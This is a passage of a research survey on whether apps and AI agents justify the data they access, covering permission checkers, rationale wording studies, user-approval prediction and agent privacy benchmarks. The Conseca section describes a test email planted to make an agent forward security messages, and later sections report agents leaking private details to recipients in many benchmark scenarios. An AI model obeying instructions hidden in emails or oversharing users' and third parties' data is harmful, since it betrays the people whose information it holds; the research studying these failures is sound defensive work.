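Later systems addressed the same question as WHYPER but analyzed the text differently. According to Sen and Can, AC-Net (2019) learned the meanings of words from app descriptions on Google Play and used a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, which lets it take word order into account. In *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions*, Feichtner and Gruber (2020) evaluated another neural network on 77,000 descriptions. Its precision ranged from 71% to 93%, depending on the group of permissions. They also added a method that highlights the words behind each prediction so that a human reviewer can check them.

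*Bad Diagnosis* (2026), a study of medical apps, uses BERT, a language model already trained on general text, for the matching. The researchers trained it further on AC-Net's 24,724 description sentences. Human annotators had labelled each sentence with the permissions a reader could reasonably infer from it. The model predicts which permissions each medical app's description justifies, and the researchers count any others in the app's manifest as over-requested.

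BERT did better than earlier systems on two standard measures, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sentence that implies a permission above a random one that doesn't. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Both measure performance across every possible cut-off, whereas the figures for WHYPER and AutoCog are each for a single cut-off, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress since 2014.

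The practical gain may be modest. AutoCog agreed with human readers in 93% of its test cases, so a better model could improve little on the permissions it covered. BERT did only slightly better than DistilBERT, a smaller version of the same model. The AC-Net sentences cover only 16 permissions, so *Bad Diagnosis* ignores everything else in an app's manifest. A newer language model could presumably be asked about any permission, but it would still find nothing in a description that doesn't address it.

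*PrivacyAssist* (2026) is an agent-based system that compares an app's permissions with its Data Safety section instead of its description. In this section of a Google Play listing, the developer declares which data the app collects and shares. The system is meant to warn users of inconsistencies as they arise and explain them in plain terms. The Data Safety section is more useful for this comparison than a promotional description because the developer can hardly avoid discussing data there. But the developer writes this section too, and inaccurate declarations are among the threats the system is meant to address.

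### What these checks miss

App descriptions rarely mention some permissions. Pandita and colleagues expected WHYPER to fail on the internet permission, because nearly every app goes online and a graph of reasons for doing so would be useless. AutoCog's evaluation excluded three permissions because 10% of descriptions or fewer gave a reason for them, so its 92% scores leave out some of the hardest cases. Two of the three allow an app to place calls and to read the call log, which most users would probably want to know about.

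Code analysis works better for such permissions. The permission Stowaway most often found unused was the one for checking the network connection, which few developers would think to mention in a store description. For the internet permission, though, Stowaway can establish only that an app goes online. London Restaurants had an obvious reason to go online because it displayed maps, but the same permission also let it send account details to an advertiser.

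Checkers can also miss function calls made through reflection, a technique in which an app chooses a function by name while it is running. A checker that only reads the code may not be able to work out the name. Reflection is common in legitimate software, and 61% of the 900 apps that Stowaway scanned used it. In 105 of them, Stowaway could not resolve every such call, and it flagged 53% of those apps for unused permissions, compared with 33% of the rest. Some of these flags were false alarms, because a permission looks unused when the checker overlooks the call that needs it. Felt and colleagues suspected that apps with complicated code also contain more real mistakes.

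The same blind spot makes CHABADA less likely to flag an app. If the system overlooks a call that reads the user's accounts, the app looks more like its neighbours. CHABADA also doesn't analyse native code, which runs directly on the phone's processor, or code that an app generates while it runs. Gorla and colleagues suggested that running apps under automated tests might be the better option in the long run. Hidden code doesn't affect WHYPER and AutoCog, because they don't analyse code. They start from the permissions in the manifest, which also limit what hidden code can do.

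It is harder to catch a developer who invents a feature to explain a permission. Pandita and colleagues state that WHYPER "does not attempt to detect such lies". They assume that people who read the description before installing the app will notice an unexpected claim, and they point out that a false claim gives the store grounds to remove the app. That may work for a torch app that claims to need the user's contacts, but it does not work when the lie is plausible, as in their own example of a voice-note app that also eavesdrops. The code uses the microphone, the description explains why, and other voice-note apps use it too, so the app would pass every check described above.

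A developer can even avoid being flagged by CHABADA by disclosing an app's unneeded data collection in its description. Gorla and colleagues note that if London Restaurants had mentioned its advertising, CHABADA would have grouped it with advertising apps, where reading account details is normal. A restaurant guide still wouldn't need the user's phone number. The voice-notes app does need the microphone, so a checker could detect misuse only with information about what the user was doing each time the microphone came on.

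## What permission explanations say and how users respond to them

Unlike a store description, which covers a whole app, a permission rationale covers a single request, and the user sees it when deciding whether to approve that request. This makes it an obvious place to look for the reason behind a permission. Some researchers have collected rationales from apps and compared them with what the apps do. Others have shown people different wordings and counted how many approved the request.

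### What developers write

Rationales were once uncommon. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied iPhone apps when Apple still left the purpose string optional. According to Xu's course slides on the study, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 80% of the 4,400 free apps scanned requested access to protected data, and only 19% of those had purpose strings. Tan and colleagues also questioned 30 iOS developers, of whom 17 knew that purpose strings existed and 7 had used one.

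In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) automatically ran popular Android apps from Google Play and recorded 2,569 permission requests. Only 16% came with a rationale, and about half of those rationales did little more than state that the app required the permission.

*SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher share. Its testers manually used 600 mainstream apps from the Chinese market and triggered 1,031 permission requests, of which 873 (85%) had an explanation. The method probably accounts for some of the difference, since a person gets further into an app than an automated tool does. A Chinese standards body has also published guidelines on how apps should use permissions.

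The most detailed study of wording is *The Power of Words* (2025), by Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel. They trained a classifier to pick out likely rationales from the text files inside apps. It found 35,737 different sentences in 6,524 apps, and they coded a random 720 of them by hand. They also ran the apps and coded 428 screenshots of screens that contained rationales.

| What the text names | Sentences | Screenshots |
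|---|---|---|
| A specific function, such as finding petrol stations | 58% | 69% |
| Only a vague function | 12% | 14% |
| No function | 30% | 17% |

The screenshots are a better guide to what users see than sentences coded separately, because an app may display a bare request for the camera next to a sentence that gives the reason. Separate coding counts the request as giving no reason. Even when whole screenshots are considered, nearly a third named no function or only a vague one. Only 6% assured users that the app would use the permission for a stated purpose alone, or would not use it for something else.

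### Visible, well worded and accurate

Wang and colleagues assessed explanations on more than whether they named a function. They asked six experts (two privacy researchers, two app developers and two compliance specialists) what makes an explanation acceptable, and arranged the answers in three layers:

1. **Visible.** The explanation appears by the time the app makes the request. Text in a privacy policy doesn't count. Of the 1,031 requests, 158 failed here.
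2. **Well worded.** It gives a specific purpose in plain language and doesn't pressure the user. Of the 873 explanations, 70 failed. Wang and colleagues classed 43 as vague ("to provide better services"), 18 as manipulative ("must authorize for normal use") and 9 as jargon, such as "LBS services" for location-based services.
3. **Accurate.** It covers everything the permission is used for, including use by libraries from other companies. Here 246 of the 873 explanations (28%) failed.

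More than three times as many explanations were inaccurate as were poorly worded, so a checker who only reads the explanations will miss most of the faults.

To test accuracy, the researchers used each app for at least five minutes while Frida, a tool that intercepts function calls in a running program, logged access to sensitive resources such as contacts, location and the microphone. Each log entry included the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the access. The function names usually show which package the code belongs to, so the researchers could tell whether the app's own code or a library had accessed the resource.

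One navigation app told users that it requested their location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles. The call stacks showed that an advertising library from ByteDance was also reading the location in the background. A text matcher like WHYPER would accept this explanation. As with the hiking app, a checker can detect the omission only if it separates the two uses of location.

The 246 cases are probably an undercount, because a few minutes of use won't trigger everything an app can do. But a call stack shows only which code read the data. The log would look the same whether the advertising library sent the location to ByteDance or left it on the phone. The log would also look normal if the app's own code read the location to plan a route and the developer later sold it.

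### Inferring purpose from runtime behaviour

Wang and colleagues then built a tool, also called SCOPE, that uses language models to do this work. It extracts the explanation from a screenshot and judges the wording. Then it infers what the app really uses the permission for:

1. It collects the logged calls made around the time of the request.
2. It looks up the calling package in a list of known libraries, and asks a language model about any package that isn't listed.
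3. It retrieves relevant passages from the app's store description and privacy policy.
4. A language model proposes a purpose from all of this, and SCOPE compares it with the explanation the user saw.

When seven language models judged the wording of 100 explanations, the best one agreed with the researchers' labels 93.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a method based on keywords and rules. GPT-4o caught every bad explanation but also flagged 23% of the acceptable ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged no acceptable ones but missed 30% of the bad ones.

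The researchers tested purpose inference on 50 cases they had labelled by hand. The model identified the right purpose in 38 cases from the call stacks alone, and in 46 (92%) when it also had the store description and privacy policy. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy with the added documents could plausibly range from roughly 81% to 97%.

The extra text helps, but it also means relying on the developer's word again. In one case, a function with the uninformative name `BaseService.doTask` read the phone's last known location. The model could identify the purpose only when it also had the store description, which mentioned route planning and live transit navigation. That inference is reasonable if the app is honest, but a developer who lies in the description could steer the model towards the same purpose that SCOPE is meant to check. The test did not cover misleading descriptions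 separately. Developers can also obfuscate their code by replacing meaningful function names with random strings, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge would weaken the method.

SCOPE also suggests better explanations. Thirty people each compared five pairs of original and rewritten texts, and judged the rewritten one clearer in 127 of 150 comparisons. They had no information about what the apps did, so this test can't show that the new explanations were more accurate.

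### Whether an explanation raises approval

Tan and colleagues showed people screenshots of permission requests and asked whether they would allow them. According to Xu, 568 participants approved 74% of the requests with a purpose string and 66% of those without one.

Another task tested whether the explanation's content mattered. Participants saw a request from Party Planner, an app the researchers had invented, with a purpose string from a pool of 14. They rated some strings higher than others, but approval did not differ significantly between strings. Berke and Johnson (2026), in *Approximate vs Precise*, likewise summarise the study as showing that giving a reason increased approval regardless of what the reason was.

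The 2014 study found no sign that content affected approval, but it could have missed a moderate effect. Berke and Johnson put the number of participants at 772. With an even split across the 14 strings, about 55 people would have seen each one, too few to reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Xu concludes that people usually don't care about the content or don't understand it. The ratings suggest that participants could tell the strings apart when asked, so they may have decided on other grounds.

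In a 2021 experiment, Elbitar and colleagues tested rationales together with the timing of the request, using clickable mock-ups of 30 real apps. Each app had four versions, in which the request came either at launch or when the user reached the feature that needed it, and either with or without a rationale. The 473 participants, recruited through US accounts on a crowdwork site, each tried four different apps, one in each version. Every rationale began "This app requires access to your", then named the resource, such as the camera, and gave a purpose. The researchers chose the purposes after running each app and checking its code and description.

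They reported the effects as odds ratios. The odds of approval are the share of requests approved divided by the share refused, and an odds ratio is the number by which a change multiplies those odds. A rationale multiplied them by 2.73, and asking in context by 1.48. When the request came at launch with no rationale, participants approved it 74% of the time, which gives odds of 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or about 2.85. With both changes the odds become

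2.85 × 2.73 × 1.48 ≈ 11.5

which matches the 92% approval that the researchers report. By the same arithmetic, a rationale alone would raise approval to about 89%, and asking in context alone to about 81%.

Every rationale in this experiment was specific and plausible, so the results can't separate the effect of giving a good reason from the effect of giving any reason. Many participants also paid little attention to the text. They correctly recalled all or part of it in only 49% of their answers, and 37% of them believed the operating system had written it.

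### Which wordings raise approval

Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel instead showed their 960 participants a rationale with every request and varied only the wording. They combined common building blocks into 320 rationales covering the camera, location, microphone and storage. Each participant saw four, one per permission, in screenshots of apps they were asked to imagine having just installed.

The simplest version was a vague statement such as "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." Participants still approved about 64% of the time (odds of 1.76). The table shows the effect of changing one part. The last two columns give changes on a seven-point scale, and bold marks statistically significant results.

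| Change in wording | Odds ratio for approval | Felt informed | Felt in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an assurance about data | **1.43** | **+0.24** | **+0.17** |
| Add a reminder that users can change permissions later | **1.28** | +0.06 | **+0.13** |
| Name a specific function instead of a vague one | 1.12 | **+0.16** | +0.03 |
| Mention the privacy policy on the website | 1.07 | **+0.11** | +0.05 |
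| "We would like" instead of "permission is needed" | **0.71** | +0.06 | +0.07 |

The assurance read "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone." Adding it to the simplest version would raise approval from about 64% to 72%, although participants saw only a screenshot and could not check the promise. Elbitar and colleagues suggest that people may take it as a sign of openness, or wrongly believe that app stores prevent fraudulent requests. They recommend that developers include such a promise only if it is true, and that app stores verify it.

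Naming a specific function did not significantly raise approval, though the researchers caution that their design may have missed a small effect. The polite phrase "We would like" lowered approval, possibly because it makes the permission sound optional. A developer who cares only about approval therefore has more to gain from offering an assurance about data than from explaining what the permission is for.

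Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, found that neither the presence of a reason nor its content had a measurable effect on whether users allowed location access. They showed 2,579 Android users in the US a location request from a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-share app. Some participants saw no reason. Others saw a fuller reason, a reason that mentioned advertising, or just "Your location is needed for app functionality." The type of app did have an effect, with 57% of participants allowing access for the wallpaper app, 83% for the news app and 98% for the ride-share app.

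This conflicts with the earlier finding that any explanation helps. It may be because participants already knew why a ride-share app wants their location, and with approval at 98%, an explanation could hardly raise it. The reasons also differed less than their labels suggest. For the wallpaper app, the "high quality" reason was a better service and "a better experience", which would probably fail Wang and colleagues' test for vagueness. Inattention may also have contributed, since only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen. But the researchers still found no effect when they repeated the ride-share analysis for that 32% alone.

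All these experiments asked people what they would do, with none of their own data at stake. Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) studied real decisions in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, matching explanations collected from websites with Chrome's records of how visitors answered permission prompts. Approval was higher on pages with an explanatory message, whatever its tone, and a positive tone was associated with an 18% increase. Layout was more strongly associated with approval, with a 41% increase for an overlay shown before or alongside the prompt. But websites choose their own explanations, so a site with a carefully designed overlay may also have more loyal visitors or ask at a better moment. The browser's records can't fully separate these causes.

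### What users gain

The best argument for rationales is that they help people understand otherwise puzzling requests. In the 2021 experiment, showing a rationale at launch raised participants' ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.66 points for how well informed they felt and by 0.93 for how clearly they understood the purpose. The gains were smaller when the request came in context (0.29 and 0.56), presumably because participants could already infer part of the reason from the feature they were using. Rationales shown at launch also made participants slightly more satisfied with their decisions.

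The evidence on whether explanations make users feel more in control is more mixed. In the 2021 experiment, adding a rationale had no significant effect, except when the researchers excluded participants who could not recall any rationale. In the 2025 experiment, participants felt more in control both with the assurance and with the reminder that they could change permissions, as current phones allow.

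These ratings measure how people felt, and people can feel informed without learning anything. Mentioning a privacy policy raised the rating by 0.11 points, although the sentence had no link and gave no information about the request. The data assurance raised it by more than twice as much. Participants had no way to tell whether the assurance was true, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice a lie in an app they use. Experiments on apps and websites also don't settle whether users can judge an agent skill from its text.

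In their 2021 study, Elbitar and colleagues propose that phones introduce the developer's text with the app's name, so that users know who wrote it. This could correct the mistake that 37% of their participants made, but it wouldn't make the text more reliable.

### Whether a rationale is evidence of need

A rationale shows what the developer declares (D), and a checker would like to infer from it what the app needs (N). How far that inference can go depends on how much likelier the text is to come from an app that needs the access than from one that doesn't. In Bayesian terms:

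odds of need after reading = odds before × P(text | needed) ÷ P(text | not needed)

For most plausible rationales, the ratio on the right is probably close to 1. A developer whose app scans documents will write that it needs the camera "to scan your documents", but a developer who added a scanner as a pretext can just as easily write the same. A missing or vague explanation doesn't prove much either, because many ordinary apps give vague reasons or none. In 2014 most iPhone apps that requested access gave no reason, and their developers often didn't know they could give one.

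User approval is weak evidence that an app needs the access it requests, because people don't approve only the requests they have examined and found justified. Participants approved more often after a promise they couldn't check, and most of them gave a wallpaper app their location. Their choices did vary with the type of app, but that reflects what people expect from wallpaper or ride-share apps in general. It is little help in judging whether a particular developer's explanation is true.

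A rationale is more useful as a claim to test. "To scan your documents" implies that the app will use the camera only when someone opens the scanner, which a checker can test by running the app. A checker can also monitor the app's network traffic to test the assurance that no data leave the phone, although a short test could miss a later transfer. "For the app to work correctly" gives a checker almost nothing to test. Specific wording did not significantly affect approval in the 2025 experiment, so developers may have little commercial reason to provide it unless a store or regulator requires it.

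## Judging access in context, on phones and in AI agents

Whether an app uses its access for the reason it gave depends on the circumstances of each use. For a study published in 2015, researchers recorded those circumstances on phones in everyday use and asked the users which accesses they would have stopped. They drew on the theory of contextual integrity and treated an access as a likely violation if it went against the user's expectations.

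### A week of logged access

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week. Participants put in their own SIM cards and used the phones as their main ones. Whenever Android checked whether an app held a permission, the phone logged the app, the permission and the function called. It also logged circumstances such as whether the screen was on and whether the app was visible. An app counted as visible if the user was interacting with it or could otherwise notice it, for example because it was playing music.

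The phones recorded 27 million requests, over 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of them the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Many requests were harmless checks of the network connection, but apps also requested location constantly. Android's location icon appeared for only 0.04% of those location requests. The icon appeared only when apps used GPS, and they mostly used data about mobile masts and nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can also reveal a phone's location.

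The researchers wanted participants' views on particular requests, but feared that asking questions during the week would change how people behaved. So the phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for location, text messages and browser history. The researchers chose the moments by reservoir sampling, which keeps a small random sample from a stream of unknown length, and spread the screenshots over many apps and permissions. At the end of the week, each participant looked at 10 to 15 of their own screenshots and guessed what the app had accessed. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked whether the participant would have prevented the access.

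Participants wanted to block 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one. They would have blocked 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% from invisible ones. In about half of the cases they wanted to block, the access seemed irrelevant to the app's function. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant explained. In another third of these cases, they considered the data too private, whether or not the app needed it.

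The people making these judgements about need often didn't know what the app was doing. They guessed the permission correctly for 44% of requests from visible apps and 29% from invisible ones. Blocking also had no downside for them, since no app stopped working. And visibility covers only a small part of contextual integrity, because it doesn't show who receives the data.

Asking users every time would be impractical because apps used the 12 permissions about 213 times an hour per person. Fewer than half of these checks exposed sensitive data, but even those were far too many for prompts. Standard privacy questionnaires didn't predict which users would block more, so the researchers concluded that a phone would have to learn from each user's own decisions.

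### Predicting the user's next answer

In their 2017 follow-up, Wijesekera and colleagues tried to build such a system. They used data from 131 members of a University of Buffalo phone panel, who carried instrumented phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone selected a request that an app had just made, with common kinds of request more likely to be chosen, and asked whether the participant would have allowed it. The answer had no effect on the app. Participants refused 60% of the 4,224 requests they answered. More than half of the questions concerned lists of nearby Wi-Fi networks, so this one permission dominates the results.

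The researchers first measured how well existing systems would have matched these answers. The participants' phones ran Android 5.1, which granted every permission at installation, so it agreed with the median participant only 25% of the time. Android 6.0 asks once for each app and permission and remembers the answer. The researchers simulated this by applying each participant's first answer to later requests of the same kind, which gave a median error of 15.4%.

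Asking once worked much better for some people than for others. About half of the participants (53%), whom the researchers called Defaulters, allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. A remembered answer was right for them 93% of the time. It was right only 64% of the time for the other 47%, the Contextuals, who varied their answers with the circumstances.

To do better, the researchers examined about 16,000 candidate features and kept 20, in three groups:

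- habits the phone could observe without asking, such as web browsing, calls and how the user locked the screen;
- the circumstances of the request, meaning the permission, the time of day and whether the app was visible;
- the user's earlier refusal rates for the same permission and visibility, calculated both for the requesting app and for the app on screen at the time.

They trained a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes, here "allow" and "deny". The most accurate version used only the second and third groups. It halved the error but needed twice as many prompts. A second version started from the other 130 participants' answers and prompted the new user only once for each combination of app, permission and visibility.

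| Method | Median error | Prompts per user during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at installation | 75% | 0 |
| Ask once and remember | 15.4% | 12 |
| Classifier trained on randomly chosen answers | 7.8% | 24 |
| Classifier trained on other users and first answers | 3.2% | 12 |

The 3.2% figure understates the error rate for Contextuals, the people whose decisions depend on context. For them, asking once was wrong about 36% of the time. Asking 12 times reduced that error by 43%, so roughly one decision in five would still be wrong.

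The researchers also assumed that developers would not try to fool the classifier. A developer who knew that visibility mattered could have an app wait until the user opened it before collecting the data.

### Reading the screen around a request

A visible app can still request location for an advertisement at the bottom of the screen. *Keeping Context In Mind* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes COSMOS, a system that tries to detect such requests from three kinds of evidence. "Who" is the button or other screen element that led to the request. "When" is the event before it, such as a tap or the opening of a page. "What" is the text and layout of the whole screen.

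The researchers used this evidence to label 6,560 requests from 1,844 apps, a mixture of popular apps and known malware. They trained a separate classifier for each of seven permissions. On average, the best method reached 95.8% precision and 95.5% recall. It did best on sending text messages (99.8% for both) and worst on reading the device's identifier (about 89%), since apps seldom explain on screen why they need it.

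For the microphone, the "what" evidence alone achieved 95.4% precision, against 81.9% for "who" and 69.7% for "when". Adding the other two to "what" raised precision only to 96.0%. Timing did help with a walkie-talkie app that started recording as soon as it opened, although its screen told users to press and hold a button to talk.

COSMOS compares each request with the feature on screen, which avoids some false alarms that a check against the store description would raise. For example, an app may text an invitation after the user presses "Invite", even though its description never mentions invitations. But the researchers labelled the requests by looking at the same screens that the classifier used, so the 95% figures measure how well the classifier reproduces their reading of a screen. A voice-note app could display a genuine recording page and still send the audio somewhere else.

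When COSMOS is unsure, it asks the user and highlights the button or advertisement that triggered the request. In a test with 24 students and professors, 79% would have allowed a location request on a page that had both a location feature and an advertisement. Of those, 74% changed their minds once they learned that the advertisement had triggered the request.

### What a checker can see when an agent acts

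These systems rely on features that a phone has and an AI agent may lack, such as one app on screen and a short list of permissions, but an agent provides other evidence.

| Evidence | Phone | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's aim | The app and page in use | A request in the user's own words |
| The access | A fixed permission, such as location | A tool call with its arguments |
| The recipient | Rarely in the log | Often in the call, such as an email address |
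| Past decisions | Answers about the same app and permission | Earlier requests and approvals, often about other kinds of data |
| The user's awareness | Whether the app is visible | Little, if the agent is working unattended |

In some ways a tool call is better evidence than a phone permission. A call that sends an email contains the recipient and the text, so a checker can identify parts of an information flow that Android's log omits. The checker also has a purpose stated by the user rather than by a developer.

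Judging an agent's access is difficult because the agent decides what it needs as it works. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) makes this point about document retrieval, where nobody can list in advance the documents an agent will open. Permission to read something also doesn't determine where the agent may send it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may properly use a postal address to arrange a delivery but shouldn't include it in a question to product support. A rule about reading the address won't stop the agent from passing it to a third-party skill as an argument in a tool call.

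A checker also has to examine agents' actions, not only their messages. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites an experiment on live shopping sites in which web agents overshared through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text.

### Predicting what users will let an agent share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the prediction approach to agents. They argue that installation is too early to ask for permission, because nobody knows which data a task will require, and that prompting for each item would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They propose an assistant that learns from the user's past decisions and answers on their behalf.

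In the study, 205 people in the US were asked to imagine training a personal assistant. Each scenario described a task, such as booking a flight, and the data a tool requested for it. Participants could share or refuse the data, either just this once or always. A quarter of the 20 permission questions included data the task didn't need, and participants were warned that this might happen. They shared such data 78% of the time when they mistook it for necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had recognised it as unnecessary.

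The prediction model has two parts. A language model uses the user's previous decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. A recommender system adds decisions made by people with similar records. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. If the assistant acted only on its most confident predictions, it would be right 94.4% of the time but would leave about three quarters of the requests to the user.

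Participants approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in this test, so a program that approved everything would have scored 69%. The full model scored higher but would still have shared 15% of the items that participants refused. With no record of the user's decisions, accuracy fell to 66.9%, but one to four past queries raised it by 10.8 percentage points.

The test also left out every answer in which the participant wanted the agent to ask again next time. These were more than half of the answers about data the tasks needed, and were probably the hardest to predict. Even a perfect predictor would copy people's mistakes, including their habit of sharing data a task doesn't need.

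Users therefore need a way to correct the assistant. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems, plus five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions they had already granted, but few of the research systems did.

### Writing a policy for each task

Conseca, a system that Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, starts from the user's current task instead of past decisions. It works as follows:

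1. The user gives the agent a task.
2. A separate language model receives the task, the documentation of the available tools and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't see the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could hide instructions.
3. This model writes a rule for each tool function. The rule states whether the agent may call the function, what the arguments must look like, and why.
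4. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, and repeated the test five times. They also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a certain address.

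| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, blocks only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, blocks all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Under Conseca, the agent could forward the messages only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, a sensible distinction that neither fixed policy could make. But the test used one planted email in a small simulated office, so it doesn't establish how Conseca would cope with a determined attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee depends on trusting the model that writes the policy.

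That model also has to write the rules without reading the emails, so it can't predict which actions a task like "do what my manager's email asks" will require. The developers also treat tool documentation as trusted, but a third-party plugin's author would write that documentation and could use it to argue for broader access. The rules in Alice's example don't restrict the body of the email, so a reply to the right colleague could still include private information from elsewhere in her files.

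### Measuring what agents disclose

Several studies in 2026 tested for that last problem. The tests give an agent an ordinary request and access to more information than the recipient should get, with no attacker involved.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios set in six simulated apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. Each scenario specified some items that the agent had to share and others that it must not. On average, agents leaked a forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios. Leakage varied widely even among agents that shared the required items more than 75% of the time, from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not counting scenarios the agent refused.

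In a smaller test, agents operated the apps themselves. One user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message Nora with what remained. The agent sent all 12 items, four of which were scored as leaks, including reminders about the vet and the dry-cleaner. The user hadn't asked it to leave those items out, so it is debatable whether sending them was wrong. When the researchers withheld screenshots and gave agents only a text description of the screen, they detected no difference in leakage. The agents seem to have struggled mainly with choosing what to include, rather than being misled by the layout.

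In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which agents used Gmail, Slack and nine other applications through MCP tools. In one of its 936 tasks, someone in human resources asks the agent to send the hiring manager an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a record from the candidate's background check. Across 12 combinations of model and agent software, leakage ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. The software also affected leakage, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

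A single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent is safe. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in a single run. Agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time but credit-card details only 17.1%, which suggests that they recognise conventionally sensitive data better than they judge what a recipient should know. They do take some account of the recipient, though. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tested agents in simulated companies, they leaked more when writing to someone senior than to someone junior, and generally less to people outside the company.

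These percentages are better suited to comparing agents and remedies; they don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios likely to make trial agents leak.

To reduce leaks, Goel and Gurevych instructed three agents to name the recipient and the norms that applied to that recipient before writing anything. Average leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents included the required information more often. A separate filter that removed private details without knowing the task also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that only 22.5% of messages still contained the required information. The instruction only advises the model, so nothing blocks a message if the model gets it wrong.

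### Preferences, laws and norms

Every one of these tests needs an answer key that marks some disclosures as wrong. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers who apply contextual integrity to language models have been using the wrong key. They checked nine earlier works against four requirements of the theory:

| Requirement | Works that met it |
|---|---|
| Treat privacy as appropriate flow, not secrecy or minimal data | 1 of 9 |
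| Judge flows by the norms of a social setting | 0 of 9 |
| Specify all five parameters of a flow | 7 of 9 |
| Ask whether the norms themselves are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

The researchers had used laws or people's preferences in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. Preferences can also mislead, since patients may object when doctors report certain diseases to the authorities, even though the reporting serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise the experiments, because a language model's verdict can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers, and none of the nine works controlled for this.

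Their criticism also applies to the phone studies, which measured what users would refuse, and to the later *AgentCIScope*, which uses both substitutes. Guo and colleagues had a language model play three people with different attitudes to privacy. They protected an item only if the model objected to the disclosure in all three roles and a further check found that a law or regulation prohibited it. Requiring both probably removes many doubtful cases. But one model playing three roles doesn't provide three independent opinions, and neither check assesses whether the rule is a good one.

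Goel and Gurevych partly agree, acknowledging that their labels may not hold across cultures, organisations and users, and they advise anyone deploying an agent to adapt the labels. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't dismiss the earlier work. They think parts of the framework are useful for measuring preferences or legal compliance, provided researchers don't present the result as privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

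The user's preferences are a reasonable standard for an assistant deciding whether to share that user's own data, but a much worse one when the data concern somebody else. The job candidate's background check belongs to a flow between the company and the hiring manager, and a model trained on the human-resources worker's past decisions would have no information about what the candidate expected.

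## App-store rules and Google Play's warnings to developers

App stores, unlike researchers, can refuse to publish an app that requests more access than it needs. Apple and Google both set written rules on data access and review apps before release. As a milder measure, Google has also tried telling developers when similar apps work without a certain permission and letting them decide whether to request it. Directories of plugins for AI assistants now have their own written rules, many of them similar to the app stores'.

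### What Apple requires

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* allow an app to request only data relevant to its core functionality, and to collect only what the task requires. Where possible, developers should use a system picker, which shares only the photo or contact the user selects, instead of requesting access to the whole library or address book. Purpose strings must "clearly and completely describe your use of the data". Apple also holds developers responsible for the advertising and analytics libraries in their apps, so a purpose string that omits a library's use of location breaks the rules. However, a reviewer who saw only the prompt and the feature could not detect the omission.

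Apps must also respect a user's refusal to grant access. An app that posts photos must not require microphone access before letting the user upload one. If a user declines to share their location, the app should, where possible, let them type an address.

Some of the rules cover more than access. A developer may not reuse data for a new purpose without further consent, unless the law permits it. This rule applies to the hiking-app developer who uses positions already on the server to sell advertising, although reviewers can't inspect the server. Apple also bans "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", and developers must describe new features specifically in their notes to reviewers. An app that offers other software inside it may not share its data or permissions with that software unless the user explicitly agrees each time.

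### What Google requires

Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* allows developers to request sensitive access only if a current feature needs it and the store listing promotes that feature. This rules out requesting permissions early for features that don't exist yet. WHYPER and AutoCog automated part of the comparison between an app's listing and its permissions.

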